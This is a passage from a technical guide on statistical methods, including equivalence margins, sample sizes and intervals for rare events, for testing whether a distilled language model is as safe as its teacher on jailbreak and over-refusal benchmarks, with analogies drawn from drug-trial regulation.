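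A cheaper model may also attract more use. If the student receives 30,000 harmful requests a day where the teacher received 10,000, then at the running example's rates, harmful answers rise from 350 to 1,350 a day. Of the additional 1,000, 300 come from the student's higher jailbreak rate. The other 700 would occur even if the student had the teacher's rate, so no margin on the rates can prevent them.

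### Different margins for different harms

An insulting joke and working instructions for a nerve agent each count as one harmful answer, despite their difference in severity. The FDA's guidance on margins for drug trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), generally calls for a stricter margin when a treatment's failure causes irreversible harm, such as death. A developer can likewise set a separate margin for each category of harm.

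In the invented example below, the developer allows each category to add as much harm per day as 180 insulting answers would. Each category's margin is 180 divided by its number of daily requests and by the harm per answer, relative to an insulting answer.

| Category | Harmful requests per day | Harm per answer | Margin | Extra harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 6,000 | 1 | 3 points | 180 |
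| Fraud | 3,600 | 5 | 1 point | 36 |
| Weapons | 400 | 100 | 0.45 points | 1.8 |

Most people would find nearly two additional weapons answers a day far too many, which suggests that a weight of 100 is too low. With a weight of 10,000, the margin would be 0.0045 points, or about one additional answer every eight weeks. Hardly any developer could run enough prompts to test a margin that small. The European Medicines Agency considers it bad practice to respond to this problem by choosing an arbitrary margin that the study can achieve. It wants companies to acknowledge instead that they cannot show what they hoped to.

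A single margin for the overall jailbreak rate would protect poorly against severe harms. Weapons requests make up 4% of all requests here, so their jailbreak rate could rise by 25 points while the overall rate rose by 1 point.

Over-refusal needs its own margin. A needless refusal usually does little harm, since the user can rephrase or look elsewhere, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. With a million harmless requests a day, a 2-point margin allows up to 20,000 more refusals a day. That may be acceptable for recipes but not for questions about drug overdoses, where a refusal could delay help. Over-refusal benchmarks also tend to use harmless prompts that look dangerous, so a 2-point increase on such a benchmark probably corresponds to a much smaller increase in ordinary use.

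A developer might argue that the student's lower price justifies a wider margin for differences in safety. Drug regulators disagree about this kind of argument. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects or some other important advantage. The European Medicines Agency does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to widen the margin in advance. It prefers companies to demonstrate them separately and weigh them against any loss afterwards. The European approach suits a claim of equal safety better, because the meaning of "as safe as its teacher" should not depend on what the student costs. A developer can still state that a somewhat less safe student is worth releasing.

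### Keeping a fraction of the teacher's protection

Drug companies often derive their margins from the benefit that an existing drug has already demonstrated. When an effective treatment exists for a serious illness, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so the company compares its new drug with the existing one. The FDA distinguishes two margins for such trials:

- M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with placebo, estimated cautiously from earlier trials. A new drug that is worse by this much may not work at all.
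- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. It can never exceed M1, and in heart-disease trials it is often half of M1.

The heart-attack drug reteplase is an example. Earlier trials had shown that an existing drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 2.1. The FDA cautiously took 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial then ruled out a death rate that much higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

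For a distilled model, the placebo would be a model without safety training. The damaged Qwen teacher of Konig and colleagues can serve as a rough substitute. Its jailbreak rate was 92%, compared with 4% for the undamaged teacher, so the teacher's protection is the difference of 88 percentage points, with a 95% interval starting at about 81. Half of that lower bound gives a margin of about 41 points, and a student that fulfilled 44% of harmful requests would be within it.

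That is too lax, and the European Medicines Agency warns against this reasoning. Even when a treatment has a very large effect, losing a large part of it may not be acceptable. The developer could require the student to keep 95% of the protection, which gives a margin of 4 points, or 99%, which gives a margin of 0.8. But choosing between these percentages requires the same judgement about harm as choosing between the margins directly.

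EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, made a similar complaint about a draft of the FDA's guidance. It called the choice of fraction subjective and probably often poorly understood, and proposed that meeting the M1 margin be enough to show that a drug works. This makes sense for a company that only has to show that its drug is better than no treatment, but for a distilled model it would mean a margin of 81 points.

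The FDA's method is designed to show that a new drug works, and the agency notes that meeting its standard rarely shows that the drug is equivalent to the old one. For a claim of equivalence, it expects a margin justified in advance and usually smaller than M2. The international guideline ICH E10 also limits the margin to the smallest effect the existing drug can reliably be expected to have. For a distilled model, the protected fraction is therefore best used as an upper limit on the margin. This limit matters mainly when the teacher's protection is weak. If the teacher's jailbreak rate is only 2 points below that of an untrained model, a student with no protection at all could pass with a 3-point margin.

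### The smallest difference worth caring about

Psychologists usually have no placebo trials from which to set a margin. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, set it at the smallest effect size of interest and describe several ways to choose that size. Many psychological scales have no natural unit, so researchers often express effects in standardised units.

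Standardised units are a poor choice for rare jailbreaks. Cohen's h, a common measure of the difference between two rates, is 2·arcsin(√p₂) − 2·arcsin(√p₁). If the teacher complies with 1% of harmful requests and the student with 4%, h is 0.20, conventionally a "small" effect, even though the student gives four times as many harmful answers. Campbell and Gustafson recommend standardised effects only when the original units are hard to interpret, and the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with is not.

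A developer could instead look for differences that people have already accepted. The European Medicines Agency recommends citing earlier trials in which researchers judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, and consulting experts or patient representatives where such evidence is scarce. For a language model, the precedent might be an earlier update that raised the jailbreak rate by half a percentage point with no known problems. This is useful evidence only if somebody was looking for problems, since users may have "accepted" the difference because they never learned of it.

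The agency also expects a negligible difference to be smaller than the smallest important one. If a developer would retrain a model once its jailbreak rate rose by 2 points, the margin should be below 2 points.

### Percentage points or ratios?

The relative increase that a percentage-point margin allows depends on the teacher's rate of unsafe responses. If the teacher's rate is 1%, a 3-point margin allows the student a rate of up to 4%, four times as high. A ratio margin limits the student's rate to a stated multiple of the teacher's.

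| Teacher's jailbreak rate | Limit for the student, 3-point margin | Limit for the student, ratio margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 23% | 30% |

The ratio margin becomes more lenient as the teacher's rate of harmful answers rises. At a teacher rate of 20%, it allows almost 10 additional harmful answers per 100 harmful requests, which is hard to call negligible. A developer can require the student to meet both kinds of margin.

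To test a ratio margin on paired data, the developer can work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose approximate standard error is

SE = √( (b + c) / (x_S · x_T) ),

where b + c is the number of discordant prompts and x_S and x_T are the numbers of jailbreaks for the student and the teacher. In the running example, this is √(40/(45 · 35)), or 0.16. The ratio of the two rates is 1.29, with a 90% interval from 0.99 to 1.67. The student fails with a ratio margin of 1.5 and passes with a margin of 2.

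Ratio margins require many prompts when jailbreaks are rare. If the teacher's jailbreak rate is 1%, a ratio of 1.5 allows a difference of half a percentage point, one sixth of a 3-point margin. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the developer needs 36 times as many as for the 3-point margin, and somewhat more because the teacher's rate is itself an estimate.

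The anticoagulant ximelagatran shows how much the choice of margin can matter. As Campbell and Gustafson describe, two large trials compared it with warfarin for preventing strokes and other clots, using a margin of 2 percentage points declared in advance. Both met the margin, and some doctors called the drug a breakthrough. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage. In older trials comparing warfarin with placebo, between 0.6 and 4.1 patients per 100 on warfarin had such an event each year, so 2 more per 100 would have roughly doubled the rate in some of those trials.

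The FDA works through one of these trials with a ratio margin instead. In six placebo trials, warfarin had reduced the risk to 0.36 times the placebo risk, or 0.527 times on a cautious estimate. Losing all of warfarin's benefit would multiply the risk by 1/0.527, or about 1.90, and losing half of it, on a logarithmic scale, would multiply the risk by √1.90, or 1.38. The 95% interval for ximelagatran's risk relative to warfarin ran from 0.91 to 2.12. Because that interval includes both 1.38 and 1.90, the trial, which had passed with a 2-point margin, did not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than placebo.

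The FDA also prefers ratios for many heart-disease trials because they tend to stay more stable when the underlying risk changes. As care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients died even without streptokinase, so its benefit in percentage points shrank. The FDA therefore used a ratio margin of 1.14 for a later drug, tenecteplase.

It is less clear that ratios are stable for jailbreaks. In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, the Gemma student trained with chat markers had 4.2 times its released teacher's jailbreak rate on SORRY-Bench (39 points higher), but only 1.4 times on HarmBench (5.5 points higher). Neither the ratio nor the difference was similar across the two benchmarks, so a developer should set and test a separate margin for each benchmark.

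### How small losses add up

Developers may distil a student from a teacher and later use that student or its successor as the teacher for another. If each student only has to be within 2 percentage points of its teacher, the third student can be 6 points worse than the first teacher. A jailbreak rate of 3.5% could rise to 9.5% without any step exceeding the margin. Ratio margins also compound, and three steps with a margin of 1.5 each allow a rate about 3.4 times the original.

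A student that is exactly 2 points worse than its teacher has only a 5% chance of passing each test, so three in a row would rarely all pass and produce the full 6-point loss. Slightly smaller losses are more dangerous because they pass much more often. With 10,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.2 points, a student that is 1.5 points worse passes about 80% of the time. Three such students in a row would all pass about half the time, leaving the last one 4.5 points worse than the first model.

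Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014) examines registered and published trials and concludes that the margins researchers choose do not prevent this decline on average. It suggests that some researchers may set wide margins to avoid the expense of very large trials.

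Flaws in a trial can accelerate the process. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Each wrongly accepted treatment then lowers the standard for the next trial.

The remedy is to compare every new student with a fixed reference, the first teacher, as well as with its immediate teacher. With a 2-point margin, the third student in the example above would almost certainly fail the comparison with the first teacher. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials, not only on its result in a later head-to-head trial.

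This requires keeping the first teacher available, because its old answers don't show how it would respond to new attacks. A developer who reaches the teacher only through another company's paid interface may lose access when that company retires it. An absolute ceiling, such as a jailbreak rate of 5% on a fixed set of prompts, offers some protection in that case. It would also rule out a first teacher that was never safe enough to serve as a reference.

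### Choosing the margin after seeing the results

A researcher who sets the equivalence margin just outside the observed confidence interval will always pass the test. Campbell and Gustafson point out that the usual 5% limit on wrong passes then no longer applies.

Smaller changes to the margin are also harmful. Suppose the developer decides beforehand that a 2-point increase is too much, but widens the margin to 3 points after a failed test. With the running example's standard error, a student that is really 2 points worse would then pass about 48% of the time, instead of 5% under the original margin. This student would be equivalent to its teacher within 3 points, but the developer would be releasing a model that it had previously considered too unsafe.

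Campbell and Gustafson point out that the test is valid if the margin is independent of the data, even if someone chooses it after the data are collected. They cite a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, whose maker had not declared a margin. The FDA's reviewer applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a blood-sugar measure, and accepted that the drug was non-inferior because the confidence interval ended at 0.3, below that margin.

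Developers of language models have no comparable standard margin, so one chosen after seeing the results is hard to defend. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages this practice in drug trials because a company can rarely prove that the data did not influence its choice. A margin chosen in advance can still be a bad one, as the ximelagatran trials showed.

Narrowing a margin after seeing the results is less suspicious than widening it. Campbell and Gustafson quote older European advice that a company may claim a narrower range if its confidence interval fits inside the declared margins, but may not widen the margins if the interval extends beyond them. They note that this could reward researchers for declaring the widest margin they can and narrowing it later. The European Medicines Agency now treats such narrowing as a series of additional tests and asks companies to plan for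 it. These tests can raise the error rate when a trial also tests secondary outcomes.

Readers can also apply their own margins to a published interval, as Koobs and Koning propose. They trace the idea to Westlake's work in the 1970s, before regulators settled on fixed margins. They also prove that an upper bound on the difference gives an upper bound on the resulting harm, provided that harm never falls as the difference grows.

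The upper bound in the running example is 2.04 points. If the benchmark represents its traffic, a company that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day can conclude with 95% confidence that the student would give at most 204 more harmful answers a day than the teacher. The company can use the student if it tolerates 300 more a day, but should not if it tolerates only 100.

A developer who publishes the interval still needs to declare a margin. Many readers will see only the claim that the student is as safe as its teacher, and a developer who makes that claim has already decided for them that the remaining difference is negligible.

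## How many prompts does the test need?

The number of prompts depends on the margin, the share of discordant prompts, the true difference between the models and the power the developer wants. In the running example, 4% of the 1,000 prompts are discordant and the margin is 2 points. A student exactly as safe as its teacher would pass TOST about 87% of the time, but a student 1 point less safe would pass only about 48% of the time, even though 1 point is half the margin. This calculation is worth doing before the test, because an inconclusive test takes as much work as a conclusive one.

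### If the two models are equally safe

The student passes TOST if the observed difference, in either direction, is smaller than m − 1.645 · SE. When the true difference is zero, the observed difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of SE, so the probability of passing is

power = 2 · Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

with Φ as in the formula for observed power. Let β be the chance of failure that the developer will accept, so that the power is 1 − β. Solving for the margin gives

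m/SE = z(1−α) + z(1−β/2),

where α is the 5% level of each one-sided test and z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The standard error is sd/√n, where sd is the standard deviation of the result on a single prompt. The required number of prompts is therefore

n = ( (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2)) · sd / m )².

The formula uses half of β because an equally safe student can fail by chance in two ways, by looking too much worse than its teacher or too much better. Both one-sided tests must reject for the student to pass, so a developer who accepts a 20% chance of failure can allow each test only 10%. The two z values are then 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is 8.56.

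When both models answer the same prompts and have the same true rate, sd² is the share of discordant prompts. With 4% discordant prompts and a 2-point margin, 80% power requires 8.56 · 0.04/0.02², or about 860 prompts.

When the models answer separate sets of prompts, sd² is 2p(1 − p), where p is the rate they share. If both refuse 95% of harmful prompts, sd² is 0.095, and a test with a 3-point margin needs 8.56 · 0.095/0.03², or about 900 prompts per model. A paired test with 4% discordant prompts would need about 380 for the same margin.

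Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts the test needs. With 4% discordant prompts, a 1-point margin requires about 3,400 prompts. The 0.2-point margin, derived earlier from a tolerance of 20 extra harmful answers a day, requires about 86,000.

### If the student is slightly worse

Most investigators assume a true difference of zero when they plan an equivalence study. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* calls this assumption optimistic and possibly unrealistic. It is optimistic for distillation, because students in published comparisons have often had higher jailbreak rates than their teachers.

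If the true difference is δ, the student has only m − |δ| points to spare on one side. Nearly all its failures then happen on that side, so β stays whole:

n = ( (z(1−α) + z(1−β)) · sd / (m − |δ|) )².

If the student is truly 1 point worse than the teacher and the margin is 2 points, 80% power requires about 2,470 prompts, nearly three times as many as for an equally safe student. In this case sd² is 0.04 − 0.01² = 0.0399 and the square of 1.645 + 0.842 is 6.18, so the number of prompts is 6.18 · 0.0399/0.01².

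| True difference | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 860 | 1,080 |
| 0.5 points | 1,120 | 1,530 |
| 1 point | 2,470 | 3,420 |
| 1.5 points | 9,840 | 13,630 |

(The table assumes a 2-point margin and 4% discordant prompts.)

Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives the same rule, with β halved if the true difference is zero and whole otherwise, as the starting point for an exact calculation. The rule alone works badly for very small differences. If the student is 0.1 points worse, it gives about 685 prompts, and the actual power is 67% instead of 80%, because the student can still fail on both sides. The developer can avoid this problem by calculating the power directly,

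power = Φ((m − δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1,

and raising n until it reaches 80%. Shieh's exact version also allows for uncertainty in the standard error, which matters in small studies. In 12 scenarios with 100,000 simulated datasets each, it never missed the simulated power by more than 0.25 percentage points.

A developer who plans for a true difference of zero and runs 860 prompts has only a 43% chance of passing a student that is 1 point worse. If the developer is willing to accept a 1-point loss, which lies inside the margin, the test should usually pass such a student, and 2,470 prompts is the better target.

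### Fewer prompts for a one-sided claim

A non-inferiority test needs fewer prompts than TOST when the models are equally safe, because only one test has to reject. Its formula uses the whole of β, as does the formula in *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials*. With 4% discordant prompts and a 2-point margin, the requirement falls from 860 prompts to about 620. If the student is really 1 point safer than its teacher, about 270 prompts are enough. But if it is 1 point worse, the non-inferiority test needs the same 2,470 prompts as TOST, because the upper test was already the one likely to fail.

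A complete claim of non-inferiority also covers over-refusal, so the student has to pass two tests, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts. If each test has 80% power and their results are independent, the student passes both only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each to 90% increases that to 81%. In the running example, where 3% of the harmless prompts were discordant, 90% power on each test requires about 860 harmful and 640 harmless prompts with 2-point margins. A developer who sets separate margins for different categories of harm needs a full set of prompts in each category.

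### Planning tables from compressed models

All of these calculations need the share of discordant prompts, which developers rarely know before the test. Singh measured this share in the 1,707 comparisons of compressed models mentioned earlier, using published answers from models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Singh then calculated how many questions an equivalence test would need on 11 accuracy benchmarks, assuming no true difference.

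The table below gives some of the results for a 2-point margin. The last column corrects an error in the formula.

| Benchmark | Median share of discordant questions | Reduction from pairing | Singh's number | Number for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 14.7 times | 519 | 720 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 4.5% | 7.1 times | 695 | 960 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 9.7 times | 749 | 1,040 |
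| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 2.3 times | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 4.0 times | 1,416 | 1,960 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 14.0% | 3.6 times | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 4.2 times | 1,855 | 2,570 |

How often the two models disagree determines how many prompts the test needs, and the difficulty of the questions is a poor guide to that number. GPQA is harder than MMLU (the original models had a median accuracy of 37% on GPQA and 49% on MMLU), but it needs only about a third as many questions. Similarly, a test using attacks that nearly always work on both teacher and student could need as few prompts as one using attacks that nearly always fail on both.

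The share of discordant questions varies widely around the median. In the middle half of the GSM8K comparisons, it ranged from 4.0% to 19.8%, so the corrected requirement ranges from about 860 to 4,250 prompts. Singh recommends planning with the median for a typical model and the upper quartile for a cautious estimate, but never with the lower quartile.

### The error in the formula

Singh's formula uses z(1−β) where the derivation above gives z(1−β/2). In the appendix on the method, Singh explains why α is one-sided but does not discuss how to divide β between the two tests. With Singh's numbers of questions, the student passes each one-sided test 80% of the time when the models are equally accurate. It fails one test 20% of the time and the other a further 20%, so it passes both only 60% of the time. Passing both 80% of the time takes 8.56/6.18 = 1.39 times as many questions, which raises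 the overall median from 1,855 to about 2,570.

Other sources support the correction. Lakens gives a formula with half of β for a true difference of zero. UC Davis Health works through an example with a success rate of 85%, a margin of 10 points and 80% power, for which an online calculator gives 219 people per group. The formula also gives 219 with half of β, but 158 with all of it. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* also gives Singh's mistaken formula, with all of β, for two groups with equal rates.

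Singh did correct another part of the calculation. The project's software used 1.96 as the critical value for α, which is right for a two-sided significance test. Singh replaced it with 1.645 because 1.96 would have inflated every required number of prompts by about 27%. The larger numbers would have given about 75% power, which is closer to the intended 80% than the published numbers give.

Whether it takes more prompts to show equivalence than to detect a difference of the same size also depends on the formula. Singh writes that detecting a difference takes more, while Lakens writes that showing equivalence takes slightly more, which is correct if the true difference is zero and both tests have 80% power. With 4% discordant prompts, an ordinary two-sided test needs about 780 prompts to detect a 2-point difference, and an equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 860.

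The published tables are still useful for a one-sided non-inferiority test, where using the whole of β is correct. The reductions from pairing also still hold, because the paired and independent calculations contain the same error. But the correction matters for the one borderline case in Singh's audit of published claims, a paper that tested 1,838 questions. Using a low estimate of disagreement, Singh calculated that the paper needed 1,364 questions, but the corrected figure is about 1,890.

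### Measuring disagreement in a pilot

The tables include no safety benchmarks, and Singh warns against applying them to benchmarks they omit. They also describe compressed copies of a model, whereas a distilled student may differ from its teacher in architecture and training history. A developer therefore needs to measure disagreement on the actual safety prompts.

Expected jailbreak rates narrow the range only a little. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the share of people on whom two medical tests disagree. Applied to jailbreak rates p₁ and p₂, they are

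|p₁ − p₂| ≤ discordant share ≤ p₁ + p₂ − 2 · p₁ · p₂.

The upper limit is the share we would expect if success on one model were unrelated to success on the other. With the running example's rates of 3.5% and 4.5%, the discordant share lies between 1.0% and 7.7%. If the student is really 1 point worse, a test with a 2-point margin could therefore need anywhere from about 610 to 4,750 prompts.

Some software takes the correlation between the two models' labels as input instead of the discordant share. R Documentation's *size.equiv.prop.ps* describes one such function for paired equivalence tests and recommends entering the smallest plausible correlation to get a cautiously large sample. The correlation in the running example is 0.48, but a developer would have to guess it before running any prompts.

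A pilot can replace the guess at the discordance rate, though a small one leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 8 of 200 prompts are discordant, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 7.7%. For equally safe models and a 2-point margin, the test would then need between 440 and 1,650 prompts. If 20 of 500 are discordant, the range narrows to between 560 and 1,310. Planning for the upper end takes more prompts but makes an inconclusive result less likely.

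The developer can also update the estimate during the main test by counting discordant prompts without looking at which model they favour. If 24 of the first 300 prompts are discordant, the share looks closer to 8% than 4%, and the developer can double the planned total of 860. This should hardly affect the 5% limit on wrong passes, because the developer still doesn't know whether the student is passing. Adding prompts after each failed test until the student passes would break that limit, because each new test gives an unsafe student another chance to pass by luck.

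### What existing benchmarks can support

Most developers start with a public benchmark of fixed size. Turning the formula around gives the smallest margin that a benchmark of n prompts can support with 80% power, for equally safe models:

m = 2.93 · sd / √n.

| Test set | Prompts | Smallest margin, 4% discordant | Smallest margin, 10% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.9 points | 9.3 points |
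| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Harmless instructions used for *SafeSteer* | 805 | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench | 1,212 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Multilingual jailbreak test of Zhang and colleagues | 3,150 | 1.0 points | 1.6 points |

If 4% of prompts are discordant, JailbreakBench can support a margin of only about 6 points. For a teacher with a jailbreak rate of 4%, that margin would allow the student a rate of nearly 10%. If the student is slightly worse than the teacher, the smallest workable margin is even wider.

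The figures for the larger sets are too optimistic because they were calculated as if the prompts were independent. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* multiplies the sample size for an equivalence trial by the design effect. With the earlier design effect of 3.7 for ten prompts per goal, the test needs about 3,170 prompts instead of 860, spread over 317 different goals. HarmBench's jailbreaks have about four prompts per goal, so with the same correlation of 0.3 within goals, the design effect is about 1.9. This raises the smallest margin from 1.7 to 2.3 points, before allowing for shared templates.

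*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of language models on the US law school admission test, used TOST with a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions. For an official exam with 77 questions, it sensibly reported only significance tests, because the exam was too small for that margin. By the formula above, 77 questions would have given 80% power only if the answers being compared differed in correctness on fewer than 0.4% of them, which is less than one question. Even 1,037 questions are enough only if that share is below about 4.8%.

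When new prompts are hard to find, a developer can sample more answers to each existing prompt. With the variances between and within prompts assumed earlier, five answers per prompt would lower the requirement for a 2-point margin from about 860 prompts to 440. This would take more computing time, because the models would have to generate about 4,400 answers in total instead of 1,700. Extra answers also can't fully make up for a very small number of prompts. Even with unlimited answers to each of its 100 prompts, JailbreakBench couldn't support a margin smaller than about 3.7 points.

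Removing prompts on which the models are sure to agree would also save computing time. Kübler and colleagues recommend this for detecting lost accuracy, and it can work for equivalence tests too if the developer adjusts the margin. Suppose half the prompts never produce a disagreement. Removing them raises the share of prompts on which the models disagree from 4% to 8%, and a 2-point margin on the full set becomes a 4-point margin on the shortened one. The test then needs about 430 prompts instead of 860.

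It is hard to know which prompts are safe to remove. Kübler and colleagues chose which prompts to remove using only repeated runs of the original model. If a developer did this with a teacher's refusals, the shortened test would leave out the requests that the teacher always refuses. A student that fulfils some of those requests would then look safer than it is. Before removing any prompts, the developer would therefore need evidence from similar students as well as the teacher.

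## What changes when jailbreaks are rare or never occur?

A test needs fewer prompts when jailbreaks are rare, but the calculation fails when none occur. If neither the teacher nor the student fulfils any of 300 harmful requests, the standard error is zero by either formula, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0 and the TOST statistics require division by zero.

Depending on the software, the test may then report a pass, a failure or an error. In Kadadekar's *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), two equivalence tests failed for this reason alone, although each compared two identical scores.

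### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The earlier sections used the Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from the observed rates, so a model with an observed jailbreak rate of 0% adds nothing to it, as if its results could never vary. But a model with a true jailbreak rate of 0.5% would still get through 300 prompts without a jailbreak 22% of the time. The same problem occurs at 100%, such as when both models refuse every harmful prompt. The paired formula gives a standard error of zero whenever there are no discordant prompts (those where only one model complied), even if both models fulfilled the same 20 requests. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling 300 zeros produces only zeros.

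The Wald formula can be used once a single jailbreak occurs, but it is still unreliable. Suppose the teacher fulfils none of 300 requests and the student fulfils one. The upper end of the Wald interval for the difference is 0.88 percentage points, so the student passes with a margin of 1 point. But a student whose true rate is 1% would fulfil at most one of 300 requests about 20% of the time. If the teacher's true rate is zero, this student is worse by exactly the margin and should pass only 5% of the time.

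### Wilson's interval and Newcombe's

Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval for a single rate in 1927. Instead of computing one standard error from the observed rate p̂, Wilson's method tries every possible true rate p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate is close enough:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

Here z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends:

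( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

With no jailbreaks, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is z²/(n + z²). For 300 prompts this is 2.706/302.706, or 0.89%.

Robert Newcombe extended the method to the difference between two rates. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, prefer this interval for samples above 30 because it copes slightly better than its rivals with rates near 0 or 1. Let l and u be the ends of each model's Wilson interval, with S for the student and T for the teacher. The interval for the difference d runs

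from d − √( (p̂_S − l_S)² + (u_T − p̂_T)² ) to d + √( (u_S − p̂_S)² + (p̂_T − l_T)² ).

The upper end of the interval combines the distance from the student's estimated jailbreak rate to its upper limit with the distance from the teacher's estimated rate to its lower limit, because underestimating the student's rate or overestimating the teacher's would make the student look too safe.

In the Llama-2 pair of Konig and colleagues, the teacher had 1 jailbreak in 100 requests and the student had 2. The Wilson interval is 0.22% to 4.36% for the teacher and 0.66% to 5.86% for the student. Newcombe's interval for the difference therefore has an upper end of 1 + √(3.86² + 0.78²), or 4.9 points, and a lower end of −2.6. The Wald interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8. With a margin of 4 points, this student would pass on the Wald interval but fail on Newcombe's.

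For models that answered the same prompts, Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, subtracts a term under each square root. This term is twice the correlation between the two models' labels times the product of the two distances. Pairing therefore narrows the interval when the correlation is positive.

### Score tests

A score test applies Wilson's idea to the equivalence test. It keeps the numerator, m − d (the margin minus the observed difference), but divides it by the standard error that would hold if the student were m points worse.

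Farrington and Manning's version is for separate samples. The developer first finds the two true rates, exactly m apart, that make the observed counts most probable. These go into the independent formula to give the standard error, and the student passes if the resulting z is above 1.645. When neither model has a jailbreak, the best-fitting rates are 0% for the teacher and m for the student, so

z = m / √( m(1 − m)/n ) = √( nm/(1 − m) ).

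The student passes with 300 prompts and a 1-point margin (z = 1.74) but fails with 100 prompts and a 2-point margin (z = 1.43).

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, derived the paired version. Let q_S be the true share of prompts that jailbreak only the student and q_T the share that jailbreak only the teacher. Tango's test finds the most probable values with q_S − q_T = m and uses

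SE = √( (q_S + q_T − m²)/n ).

This is the earlier paired formula with fitted shares in place of observed ones. With b prompts that jailbreak only the student and c that jailbreak only the teacher, q_S is the larger solution of

2n·q² − (b + c + (2n + b − c)·m)·q + b·m(m + 1) = 0.

In the running example, where b is 25, c is 15 and the margin is 2 points, the fitted shares are 3.2% and 1.2%. With 40 discordant prompts, the correction has little effect, raising the standard error from 0.63 to 0.66 points and the p-value from 0.057 to 0.066.

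The choice of equivalence test matters a great deal when only one paired result differs. Tango reanalysed a trial in which 44 people tried two ways of disinfecting contact lenses. Heat worked for everyone and hydrogen peroxide for all but one. The original analysts found no significant difference (p = 0.5) and concluded that the methods were equivalent, which Tango called unacceptable. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the Wald formula gives an equivalence p-value of 0.0003, while Tango's test gives 0.044. Peroxide passes both tests, but Tango's method rules out only losses greater than 9.6 points, while the Wald interval suggests that the data rule out any loss greater than 6.0.

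### Zero jailbreaks in 300 prompts

There is also an exact answer when a model has no jailbreaks. If its true rate is p, the chance of a clean run of n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand drew doctors' attention to this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. For 0 jailbreaks in 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%.

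The upper bound on the student's jailbreak rate is also an upper bound on the student's rate minus the teacher's, because the teacher's rate can't be below zero. This bound is slightly higher than the limit from Newcombe's method and the score tests, which all give the same limit when the teacher has no jailbreaks. The table shows the upper limits for 300 prompts per model.

| Student's jailbreaks (teacher has none) | Wald | Newcombe and score tests | Exact |
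|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.89 points | 0.99 points |
| 1 | 0.88 points | 1.48 points | 1.57 points |
| 2 | 1.44 points | 1.99 points | 2.08 points |
| 3 | 1.95 points | 2.48 points | 2.56 points |

With 100 prompts each and no jailbreaks, Newcombe's limit is 2.6 points and the exact limit is 3.0. The exact limit is safer when no jailbreaks occur. With 300 prompts each, Newcombe's limit is 0.89 points, but a student with a true jailbreak rate of 0.89% would produce no jailbreaks 6.8% of the time, somewhat more than the test's nominal 5%.

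If the student produces no jailbreaks, relatively few prompts can support a narrow margin. The exact bound needs 299 prompts for a margin of 1 percentage point and about 1,500 for 0.2 points, compared with some 86,000 for 0.2 points when 4% of prompts are discordant. But a single jailbreak at these smaller sample sizes would put the bound above the margin. A student with a true jailbreak rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of producing none on 299 prompts and only a 22% chance on 1,500.

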